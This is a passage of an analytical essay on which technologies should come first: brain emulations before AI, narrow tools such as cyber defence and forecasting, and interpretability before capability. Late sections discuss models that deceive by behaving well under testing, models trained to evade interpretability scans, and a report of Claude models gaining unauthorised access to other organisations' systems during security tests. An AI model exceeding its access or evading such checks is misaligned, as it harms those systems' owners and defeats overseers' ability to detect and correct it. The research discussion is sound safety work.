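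Suppose AI carries a 20 per cent risk if it comes first. Emulations carry an 8 per cent risk of their own but cut the risk from AI to 10 per cent. The total risk with emulations first is

1 − 0.92 × 0.90 = 17.2 per cent,

so they are worth having. If they cut the risk from AI only to 14 per cent, the total is 20.9 per cent and the advantage is gone.

More generally, let a be the risk from AI if it comes first, e the risk from emulations, and a′ the risk from AI once emulations exist. Emulations first is the safer order when

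a′ < (a − e)/(1 − e).

With a at 20 per cent and e at 8 per cent, the break-even point is about 13 per cent. It moves a lot with the starting risk:

| Risk from AI if it comes first | Emulations must cut it to below | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible | – |
| 20% | 13.0% | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 45.7% | 4.3 points |
| 86% | 84.8% | 1.2 points |

An optimist about AI should avoid emulations, because the extra transition is more dangerous than the AI transition it is meant to help with, but a pessimist needs only a small improvement in the AI transition to justify them. Without using numbers, Bostrom similarly concluded that developing emulations first looks attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about people's ability to manage the arrival of AI.

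The last row comes from the 2011 workshop, whose report gave about a 14 per cent chance of a "win" if AI designed from scratch came first, according to a participant in the online discussion. The workshop may have meant more by a win than mere survival, so treating the other 86 per cent as catastrophe probably overstates its pessimism. But people with anything like that outlook would naturally be interested in emulations. An informal poll at a 2009 workshop had also found a vast majority who thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer, as Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*

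Eth replied to Bostrom that nearly all the danger lies in the second transition. The world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none has taken over, so a few more shouldn't be catastrophic. Small errors in an emulation might be tolerable because brains cope with small disturbances, and psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. If these points justified lowering the estimated risk from emulations to 2 per cent, the total in the first example would fall from 17.2 to 11.8 per cent.

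Comparing emulations with existing people seems too comforting, though, because no dictator has ever been able to make a million loyal copies of himself or think a thousand times faster than his opponents. Bostrom also points out that people can be selfish and cruel, and that nobody knows how a person would behave after being copied into a computer, enhanced and given a chance to take over the world. Slow, expensive emulations would be much less dangerous, but also less useful.

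Emulations might also arrive too suddenly for people to adapt. Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect them to bring a slower transition than AI. The reading guide *Superintelligence 27* adds that there may be an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, since a nearly complete emulation might do little useful work while a complete one does a great deal.

In their 2013 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought much depended on computer security, since emulation would be far more destabilising if thieves could easily steal computing power or the emulations running on it. Their case for earlier emulation rests on a more gradual transition, so it would hold even if AI didn't exist.

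### When a push for emulation produces something else

Even someone who is sure that emulations should come first might be wrong to fund them, because the research could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying a particular person. Bostrom calls this sort of link a technology coupling. Salamon also pointed out that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would speed up brain-like AI too. She was less sure that anyone could make emulation come first than she was of any other part of her case.

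Bostrom suspects that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous of the three kinds. Engineers could copy useful pieces of the brain without understanding how they work together, and the result wouldn't have human motives by default. Eth agrees, and describes the relationship between an AI's safety and its similarity to a brain as a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a brain, it gets messier and harder to control, until it is so close to a real person that it has that person's values.

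Suppose a push for emulation yields neuromorphic AI 85 per cent of the time, at a 25 per cent risk, and yields emulations the other 15 per cent of the time, at the total risk of 17.2 per cent from the earlier example. The overall risk is

0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 17.2 = 23.8 per cent,

compared with 20 per cent if nobody pushes and ordinary AI comes first. The push is harmful even though success would be good. It becomes worthwhile only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI is below about 36 per cent.

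In another online discussion, Shulman said it would probably be better for emulations to come before AI designed from scratch, though he warned that further analysis could easily overturn this. But he was much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of extra effort. The necessary neuroscience might lead to powerful AI well before it led to an emulation. Preparing institutions to govern emulations, or developing the theory of safe AI, might also need to start earlier.

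Participants in the 2011 workshop likewise expected neuromorphic AI to come before emulation, and their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. According to the passage quoted in the online discussion, the deciding reason was that a push would bring machine superintelligence closer, and less time to prepare seemed to lower the chance of a good outcome. A reader asked whether this was also a reason not to speed up ordinary AI, and was told that it was.

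A push could also fail to change anything, a possibility the 85 per cent example leaves out. Suppose it raises the chance that emulations come first by x percentage points and the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by y points, and otherwise leaves ordinary AI first. With the same risks as in that example, each point of x lowers total risk by 0.028 percentage points and each point of y raises it by 0.05. The push therefore helps if x is more than about 1.8 times y. A donor needs to know which parts of emulation research exceed that ratio.

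Eth thinks that nanoscale neural probes would make emulation more likely to arrive before neuromorphic AI. Emulation probably can't succeed without them, whereas neuromorphic AI might need only the general principles of how brains work. Probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake ordinary AI, but he expects this to matter less. Emulation and neuromorphic AI share most of their science, so they may arrive close together, and a small shift in timing is more likely to change which comes first when the dates are close, as in the earlier model of the gap between two dates.

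The reasoning is sound if emulation and neuromorphic AI are close and ordinary AI hasn't arrived yet. If ordinary AI comes first by a wide margin, it hardly matters which of the other two would have come second.

Scanning may also be safe to speed up. A detailed map of a brain may be of little use to AI developers without good models of what its neurons do, so a cautious funder could pay for maps but not models. But AI developers could train their systems to imitate recorded brain activity, much as language models learn to imitate text. Any project that gets close to a full emulation will also probably know how to reproduce useful parts of a brain years earlier, and it would be difficult to keep that knowledge secret for so long.

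Using machine learning as a shortcut makes the problem worse. If researchers don't know how a group of neurons learns, they could train an artificial network to stand in for it. The resulting emulation might behave like the original person for half a minute and then drift away as its artificial parts learn differently from real neurons. Each such repair adds ability without adding much evidence that the system still has human values, which were the reason for wanting an emulation.

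Modest spending on emulation now looks like it would speed up AI less than Bostrom and Salamon feared. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and this work would be a small part of neuroscience. If so, a modest push today would have little effect, good or bad. But a project large enough to produce emulations before superintelligent AI would speed up AI much more.

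### How close is anyone to an emulation?

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have known its full wiring diagram, or connectome, for nearly four decades. The most advanced simulation of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but can't learn and doesn't copy an individual worm, according to the memo. This suggests that a good map of a brain is unlikely to lead quickly to an emulation.

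Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024, researchers completed an adult fly's connectome, with roughly 140,000 neurons, and used it to simulate the whole brain. The simulation had very simple neurons and no body, but it suggested that the wiring alone determines much of what the brain does, according to *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*. The simulation study's first author later joined Eon Systems, which aims to emulate human brains. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes the fly models as reproducing the dynamics of known circuits, which is well short of reproducing everything a fly does. Scientists think full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

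Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which put the cost of the images at $200–300 million. Having people correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Better AI could remove most of that second cost, so progress in AI also brings emulation closer.

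The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen sharply since 1986, when it was about $16,000, and may reach about $1 by 2030, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). At that price, mapping all the neurons in a human brain would still cost about $86 billion. According to the same summary, the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Large computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but these simulations don't contain any person's memories. One 2024 attempt used 14,000 chips to run simplified neurons at about 1/120th of real time.

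Schons estimates that the first human brain model might arrive by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He adds that it could easily take another 20 to 50 years. According to the memo, he seems to mean a generic brain whose synapses don't change, so it would not emulate a particular person. The memo forecasts AGI much sooner, probably within five to ten years.

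As a rough estimate, suppose AGI is expected in 2034 and emulation in 2048, with a standard deviation of 10 years for the gap. Emulation then has about an 8 per cent chance of coming first, and speeding it up by a year would raise that chance by 1.6 percentage points. If having emulations first lowers the total risk by 2.8 points, as in the example above, the one-year speed-up would remove about 0.04 points of risk, before subtracting anything for neuromorphic AI. Even these figures are generous, because Schons's date is for an easier goal and his errors run mostly towards later dates.

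Bostrom wrote in 2014 that promoting emulation makes most sense if it and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. That condition no longer seems to hold, since AGI will almost certainly come first. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reconsidered emulation partly because faster AI progress makes a safer alternative more desirable, but that progress also makes emulation much less likely to arrive in time. Spending on the scale of the AI industry might change this, but nobody appears to be planning it, and such a project would also be the most likely to produce neuromorphic AI along the way.

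### Emulations built with AI's help

Emulations could still come between AGI and superintelligence. Salamon mentioned that people might use a partly controlled AGI to develop emulations, which would then help to build a more advanced AI. In that case, emulations would come too late to help people get through the arrival of AGI, but they might help with the arrival of superintelligence.

AGI could do much of the design and analysis, but it couldn't make neurons grow faster. The memo estimates 3 to 12 months to learn the rules that neurons follow, since each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, as would scanning a human brain. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence. The total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and could easily be more than a year. Even a superintelligence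 might not find a much faster way to extract so much information from a brain.

Somebody would have to stop AI from advancing for about a year, and that year would be valuable even without emulations. At the rates of progress Bostrom assumed for a pause after AGI, a year of safety work cuts a 20 per cent risk to about 11.4 per cent. If emulations add an 8 per cent risk of their own, they are worth using only if they bring the risk from AI below 3.7 per cent. If they are so slow and expensive that they add only a 1 per cent risk, the target rises to about 10.5 per cent. That is much easier to reach, but 20 emulations at five times human speed might not do enough work to reach it, especially when AGI can do the same kind of work far more cheaply.

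An emulation would therefore need to offer something that AGI can't, and the obvious candidate is trustworthiness. The memo gives reasons to doubt even this. Researchers can examine and test an AI much more thoroughly than a person, and an imperfect emulation might be effectively drunk or insane. That seems a fair warning about the first emulations, but it assumes that people will have learned to interpret an AI's inner workings. If they haven't, a well-tested copy of a known person might still be the more trustworthy adviser. Emulation would also raise moral objections, since the copying process kills the original and a badly made copy might suffer.

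Could preparation now make this sequence more likely? The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save about 0.3 months afterwards, because AGI would redo most of the work anyway. The saving matters only if a worldwide halt to AI development collapses during those few days. If the halt has a constant chance of collapsing each month and emulations take T months to build, finishing Δ months earlier raises the chance of finishing in time by at most about

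Δ/(eT),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. With Δ at 0.3 and T at 12, that is 0.9 per cent, and the memo uses 0.3 per cent because the timing probably won't be ideal. It then assumes a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful, and a 10-point cut in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying these gives a reduction of three in a million.

With 8 billion people alive, three in a million is an expected 24,000 lives, so the money wouldn't be wasted if the guesses were right. The memo still rates a $100 million programme as probably a poor buy compared with other ways to reduce existential risk. A $10 million programme might be worthwhile, because the early money achieves more per dollar. The 1 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. It would rise if governments began seriously negotiating a long halt to AI development, and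 so would the value of having scanning methods ready before the halt began.

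## What changes if powerful narrow AI tools come before superintelligence?

Brain emulations will probably come too late to help people through the arrival of AGI, but narrow AI tools are already here. These tools are strong at one kind of task, such as forecasting or finding flaws in software, but can't do most intellectual work. Some could help people prepare for superintelligence. Others make propaganda and hacking easier, and could leave people less able to cope with superintelligence.

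### Three paths

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues against planning for AGI as if it will arrive in a world like today's. Earlier AI could change who holds power, what tools they have and how seriously they take AI. These changes would affect how AGI's arrival goes. The article describes three hypothetical paths.

The first is a silent intelligence explosion. AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it rapidly speed up its own development, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence with much the same institutions as now. The most useful work beforehand would be preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown that lengthens the critical period. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI can help with them.

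On the second path, a turbocharged economy, AI agents take on increasingly large tasks and growth speeds up across many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage agents about as capable as themselves. Some people become trillionaires, and many lose their jobs. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a major political issue, governments are struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power. Forethought would prepare for this by developing legal and technical frameworks for AI agents and working to prevent a few people from gaining too much power.

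On the third path, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If this goes well, leaders will understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large international agreements that now look hopeless may become feasible. It would then make sense to prepare for ambitious agreements and put fewer resources into plans that depend on today's ways of making decisions. But the same systems could mislead everyone who relies on them, so people would also need ways to measure how trustworthy each system is.

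Forethought thinks that knowing which changes come first would guide action at least as well as knowing when AGI will arrive. Lizka, one of the article's authors, warns on the EA Forum that if earlier AI transforms the world, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless. That seems too strong for some preparation, such as learning to automate safety research, which would be useful on all three paths.

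### Influence over the earliest changes

People working today may have more influence over the first changes than over later ones. Forethought's main reason is that only people alive now can work on the earliest changes, while people in the future can also work on later ones. The number of people who pay attention to AI will probably grow, and AI itself may eventually do huge amounts of work on the remaining problems. Early changes are also easier to predict.

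Suppose 100 people work on an early change, while 10,000 will eventually work on a later one. If the two are equally important and each doubling of the workforce brings the same improvement, one more person does about a hundred times as much good on the early change. It could still be reasonable to choose the later one if it mattered more than a hundred times as much, and superintelligence might. Forethought accepts that small transformations will tend to come before big ones, so the earliest isn't automatically the best to work on.

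Some preparation for later changes also has to start early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of agreements to share power after AGI and reforms to slow-moving institutions. A later workforce of 10,000 people, or of millions of AI systems, couldn't go back and negotiate an agreement before anyone knew who would come out ahead.

The argument also depends on early changes being neglected. AI hacking was more plausibly neglected in 2025 than it is now, when governments and the largest software companies are working on it.

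### The case for planning only for a sudden jump

Many people who work on AI risk focus on something close to the silent path. Forethought sees two arguments for this. First, progress towards AGI may be too fast or abrupt for other transformative technologies to develop and spread before it arrives. Second, work aimed at the silent path has leverage, because few other people would be paying attention, the stakes would be extremely high, and the world would still look familiar enough to plan for.

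Forethought rejects the first argument because existing AI already seems nearly able to power important changes, and because technology rarely advances in large jumps. Adoption takes time, but it can be quick once a product is good enough. Events since the article appeared mostly support this reply. By December 2026 AI had visibly changed computer security without any sign of a superintelligence, so it now looks unlikely that AI will have only modest effects until superintelligence arrives. A sudden jump could still happen, but it would start from a world that AI had already changed.

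The reply about leverage is weaker. Forethought says other paths also offer extra leverage, and that in practice people often don't seem well placed to help on the silent one. Someone who has spent years on technical safety research might disagree with the second point.

A planner can also be right to focus on the silent path while thinking it the less likely outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that specialising in the silent path is worth 10 if that path happens and 2 if it doesn't, while working on early changes is worth 1 if the silent path happens and 6 if it doesn't. Specialising is then better whenever the silent path has more than about a 31 per cent chance.

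### Tools worth having early

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up uses of AI that would help people deal with the dangers of AI and other technologies. AI forecasters could warn of new technologies and their consequences. If these forecasters had good enough track records, rival governments might trust them and so come to expect the same things. Automated negotiators could consider far more possible deals than diplomats have time for, and use each side's secrets without revealing them to the other. AI inspectors could check that countries were keeping to a treaty, which might make some agreements possible for the first time. And if AI automates safety research early enough relative to research that makes AI more capable, safety techniques might keep up with those capabilities.

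Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring one forward by decades. Extra effort might bring the most profitable uses forward by only weeks or months, but it might gain years for tools that few customers will pay for. A project could collect examples of good and bad decisions for training, design a test of negotiating skill, or build the software that turns a general model into a useful forecaster. It could also persuade AI companies to reserve computing power, or get a ministry ready to adopt a tool as soon as it works. A project can do most of this without anyone else's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous use of AI often requires broad agreement.

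They argue that even small speed-ups could put a protective ability ahead of the danger it protects against. In the earlier model of the gap, if the two are equally likely to come first and the gap's standard deviation is six months, getting protection a month sooner raises its chance of coming first by 6.6 percentage points. If the standard deviation is three years, the gain is only 1.1 points.

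Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought in 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools, rising to more than half later. They also warned that coordination tools could help a small clique seize power. Tools for making binding commitments could lead to a race to extort other people with credible threats, or lock in decisions before anyone is wise enough to make them. A commenter on the EA Forum post added that an authoritarian-leaning government might get the best strategic advice first and use it to entrench itself, without the public ever learning that the technology existed.

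In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader objected that his timing model offers a false choice between building superintelligence and remaining about as wise and capable as people are now. On this view, AI that is neither autonomous nor fully general could still bring major benefits, and each improvement in people's judgement would make them less likely to take a bad gamble later. The reader acknowledged that this could be wrong if AI spread the means of destruction so widely that only a superintelligence could contain them.

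### If persuasion comes first

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) speculated about AI that could argue for any conclusion to any audience. He expected people's collective reasoning to get worse, but not massively, because the tools would improve slowly and defences would improve with them.

The tools have since become very good at persuasion, at least in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and AI moved it by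 about 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

Most of the advantage seems to come from how much AI can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered almost at once with 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against it and studied its answers.

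These experiments measured opinions straight after a conversation in which nobody argued the other side, so they don't show what happens when rival campaigns all use AI. They also provide little evidence about Kokotajlo's defences. They do show how closely a helpful tool can resemble a harmful one, because the AI had instructions to persuade by providing information, as a good adviser does. Work on AI advisers may therefore improve AI propagandists too.

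### Giving defenders a head start

Computer security offers the best evidence so far on whether people can arrange for protection to come first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They could use it to secure their own and open-source software. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public.

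According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Fixing them was harder. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Some reports were too recent to expect a fix, and Anthropic probably missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were severely short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

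Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would get access, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, the launch partners would have a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from April, and the newcomers would have a shorter one.

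Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tried to measure the scheme's effect by comparing 13 participating organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Public disclosures of flaws more than doubled at the participants relative to the Chinese firms, and the participants fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The bottleneck Anthropic described therefore seems worse for volunteers than for large companies.

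Mosk also found that the share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent. The share fell because participants disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws whether a company discloses 1,000 or 3,000, the share drops from 1.4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The result does suggest that publishing thousands of extra flaws didn't give attackers useful ideas, which was a real worry. Most of the benefit, if there is one, would come later, when attackers get models that could have found the same flaws.

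Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The scheme may therefore have indirectly helped some companies it left out. But Mosk's comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the participants, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and the data show when a company issued a patch but not whether its customers installed it.

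By late September, attackers didn't seem to have gained much from AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. But an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

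The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Glasswing, a scheme for finding unknown flaws in major software, can't do much for an organisation that never installs updates, so the rise in attacks isn't strong evidence that it failed. The rise does show that attackers didn't need to wait for a model like Mythos. On 1 December the agency published a starker warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a practice network with no planted flaw.

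### Better forecasts, but not yet better decisions

Among the helpful tools, forecasting has the clearest measured gains. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected this for November. However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

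Other evidence is more mixed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, placed AI ahead of the general public but behind the best forecasters. There is also a dispute about how the top systems do it. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. By August, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 442 of the forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters' median forecast hadn't either. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.)

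Copying a well-informed market is a sensible way to predict an interest rate, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a protective technology will arrive before a dangerous one, because such markets seldom exist for that question. Planners would most like AI to make forecasts of this second kind, and ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well it can.

Nobody seems to have measured a similar gain in negotiation or treaty verification. The epistemics-first path also requires governments to make better decisions, and good scores on a forecasting test do not show that they do.

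AI has also begun to produce important mathematics, such as Anthropic's lattice results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had predicted that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow experiments. On any of Forethought's paths, this unevenness could let attacks on encryption improve faster than organisations can replace it.

### If there is no separate narrow stage

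So far, the most powerful "narrow" abilities have largely come from general systems. According to Mosk, Mythos's hacking skill emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working on its own, without Anthropic training it specially for hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary models from the Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini families. The leading forecasting system on ForecastBench combines several language models with software that searches for information. There may therefore never be a period when people have excellent forecasting and negotiation tools but nobody has an AI that can also hack and persuade.

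This weakens the objection to Bostrom's paper but doesn't refute it, because large benefits may still come well before superintelligence. But if those benefits come from general models, developing them also creates the dangerous abilities, and people have to rely on safeguards and restricted access to prevent misuse.

It also weakens the case for building specialised tools, because the next general model may soon match them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by the forecasting site Metaculus that the software built around a forecasting model is worth about nine months of model progress. A nine-month lead could be enough to get a warning in time, but a project that builds such a tool once and then stops updating it will quickly lose that lead.

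Order still matters, though, because an ability that exists inside a model hasn't arrived until people use it at a scale that matters. Suppose one general model can power both attack and defence. Let h be the number of months by which defenders get it, or something equally good, before attackers do. Let D be the time defenders then need to put protection in place, and A the time attackers need to start using it. Protection leads by

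h + A − D.

The date of the model itself has dropped out, like the common shocks in the earlier calculation. With invented figures, and one month for attackers to get started:

| Defender | Time needed (D) | Lead with no head start | Lead with nine months' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | 4 months | −3 months | 6 months |
| Volunteer-run project | 8 months | −7 months | 2 months |
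| Hospital that must also install the patch | 14 months | −13 months | −4 months |

A month saved in patching is worth as much as another month of early access. It may be worth more, because an organisation that learns to patch faster will also be faster when the next model arrives, whereas early access has to be arranged again each time. This favours proposals from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt such as preparing institutions to adopt tools quickly, over training a specialised model. It also favours giving early access to organisations that can act on it, and paying for maintainers at those that can't.

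The proposal to influence how AI companies use their computing power also still applies, and becomes more important. If the same model can research either safety or greater capability, safety research can speed up without a separate invention. A company decides how much of each to do, and can change that decision quickly.

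## How much depends on understanding AI systems before they become much more capable?

Companies that use AI for safety research still have to decide which research to do. One candidate is interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei described a race between interpretability and model capability. He thinks nobody can stop AI progress but people can change the order in which things are built, and he wants researchers to understand models before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

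### Why Amodei calls it a race

Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming them step by step, and the result is billions of numbers that nobody designed. This makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out. Testing from the outside is least reliable for deception, because a model that meant to deceive its developers would try to behave well during the tests. Amodei compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists.

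Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In that case, it would arrive three to nine years before interpretability was reliable. Anthropic set a more ambitious target of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

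To close the gap, Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field and governments to make companies disclose how they test their models. He also wanted export controls on AI chips, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. Two years wouldn't close even the smallest of those gaps. Amodei would answer that each advance helps researchers find some problems, so the race isn't all-or-nothing.

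He also wanted interpretability early because he doubted that companies would slow down without compelling evidence of danger, and he thought such evidence would most likely come from looking inside a model. This argument is weaker now, because alarming evidence has come from behaviour alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found these cases by searching records of what the models had done.

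### What a reliable check would change

Amodei's long-term hope is a "brain scan" that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, so that a developer could check its aims before relying on it. How much this would help depends on how many problems the scan catches. Suppose one new model in ten has a harmful hidden aim, and the scan wrongly fails 5 per cent of harmless models:

| Share of harmful models the scan catches | Chance that a model which passes is harmful |
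|---|---|
| No scan | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If a company will release a model only when the chance that it is harmful is below 2 per cent, a scan that catches half of the harmful models can't change its decision, because even a model that passes is too risky. A scan that catches 90 per cent would let the company release the models that pass, which would be most of them.

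Governments could write similar rules. In 2025 Amodei opposed making scans compulsory because the methods were so immature that nobody knew what a law should require. A scan with a known error rate would remove that obstacle, and a government could then base the length of a pause on the result.

Developers could still make a good scan unreliable by training against it. Amodei says they should treat it like a hidden exam, because a model trained to pass may learn to hide the problem. Even retraining a model after it fails and then scanning it again can let a harmful model through. If each scan has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting a harmful aim that retraining never removes, the model has a 52 per cent chance of passing at least one of the next seven scans.

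### When both sides advance by degrees

Researchers will come to understand AI systems by degrees, whereas a vaccine either exists at a useful scale or doesn't. To say that interpretability comes "first", people have to choose a level of reliability for interpretability methods and a level of AI capability, then ask which one researchers will reach sooner.

One possible capability threshold is the ability to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not do this (METR, 2026).

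Anthropic has already run the right sort of experiment for testing reliability. One team planted a flaw in a model, and other teams, some using interpretability tools, tried to find it. The threshold could be that auditors find 90 per cent of planted flaws in the most capable model of the day, with false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of clean models. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so this threshold is probably a minimum.

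Whether interpretability comes before much more capable AI can depend on where people set the thresholds. Suppose auditors will find 70 per cent of flaws in 2027 and 90 per cent in 2031, while AI will automate several-week projects in 2029. Interpretability comes first if the threshold is 70 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

Reliability can also fall, because each new model may be harder to understand than the last. Suppose auditors now find 60 per cent of flaws, a year's research adds 15 points on any given model, and each year's new model lowers the rate by 10. They would gain 5 points a year and need six years to reach 90 per cent. If capability stood still, they would need only two. A slowdown in capability would therefore delay the danger and make it easier for auditors to catch up, whereas slowing down nanotechnology wouldn't normally make vaccines easier to invent.

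It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed the capability threshold. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

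AI capabilities are also advancing faster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that they are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

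Faster capability research may change the order, depending on whether interpretability research speeds up too. Suppose interpretability research was three years from the reliability threshold and capability research was four years from the capability threshold. If only capability research doubles in speed, it reaches its threshold in two years and comes first. If both double in speed, interpretability still comes first, but its lead shrinks from a year to six months.

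### Can researchers read individual neurons?

A neuron in an AI model is a small unit that outputs a single number. Researchers want to know what each neuron does, but in early language models most seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it mixes several into each neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a "sparse autoencoder", to separate the concepts. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million concepts this way in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

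Several studies in 2026 suggested that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to explain a model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that an explanation requires no more neurons than sparse autoencoder units.

In October, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original examples of superposition. He now thinks he misread them. In an old image-recognition model, almost no neurons in the last layer had made sense. When he trained a version with a better architecture but the same size and data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons.

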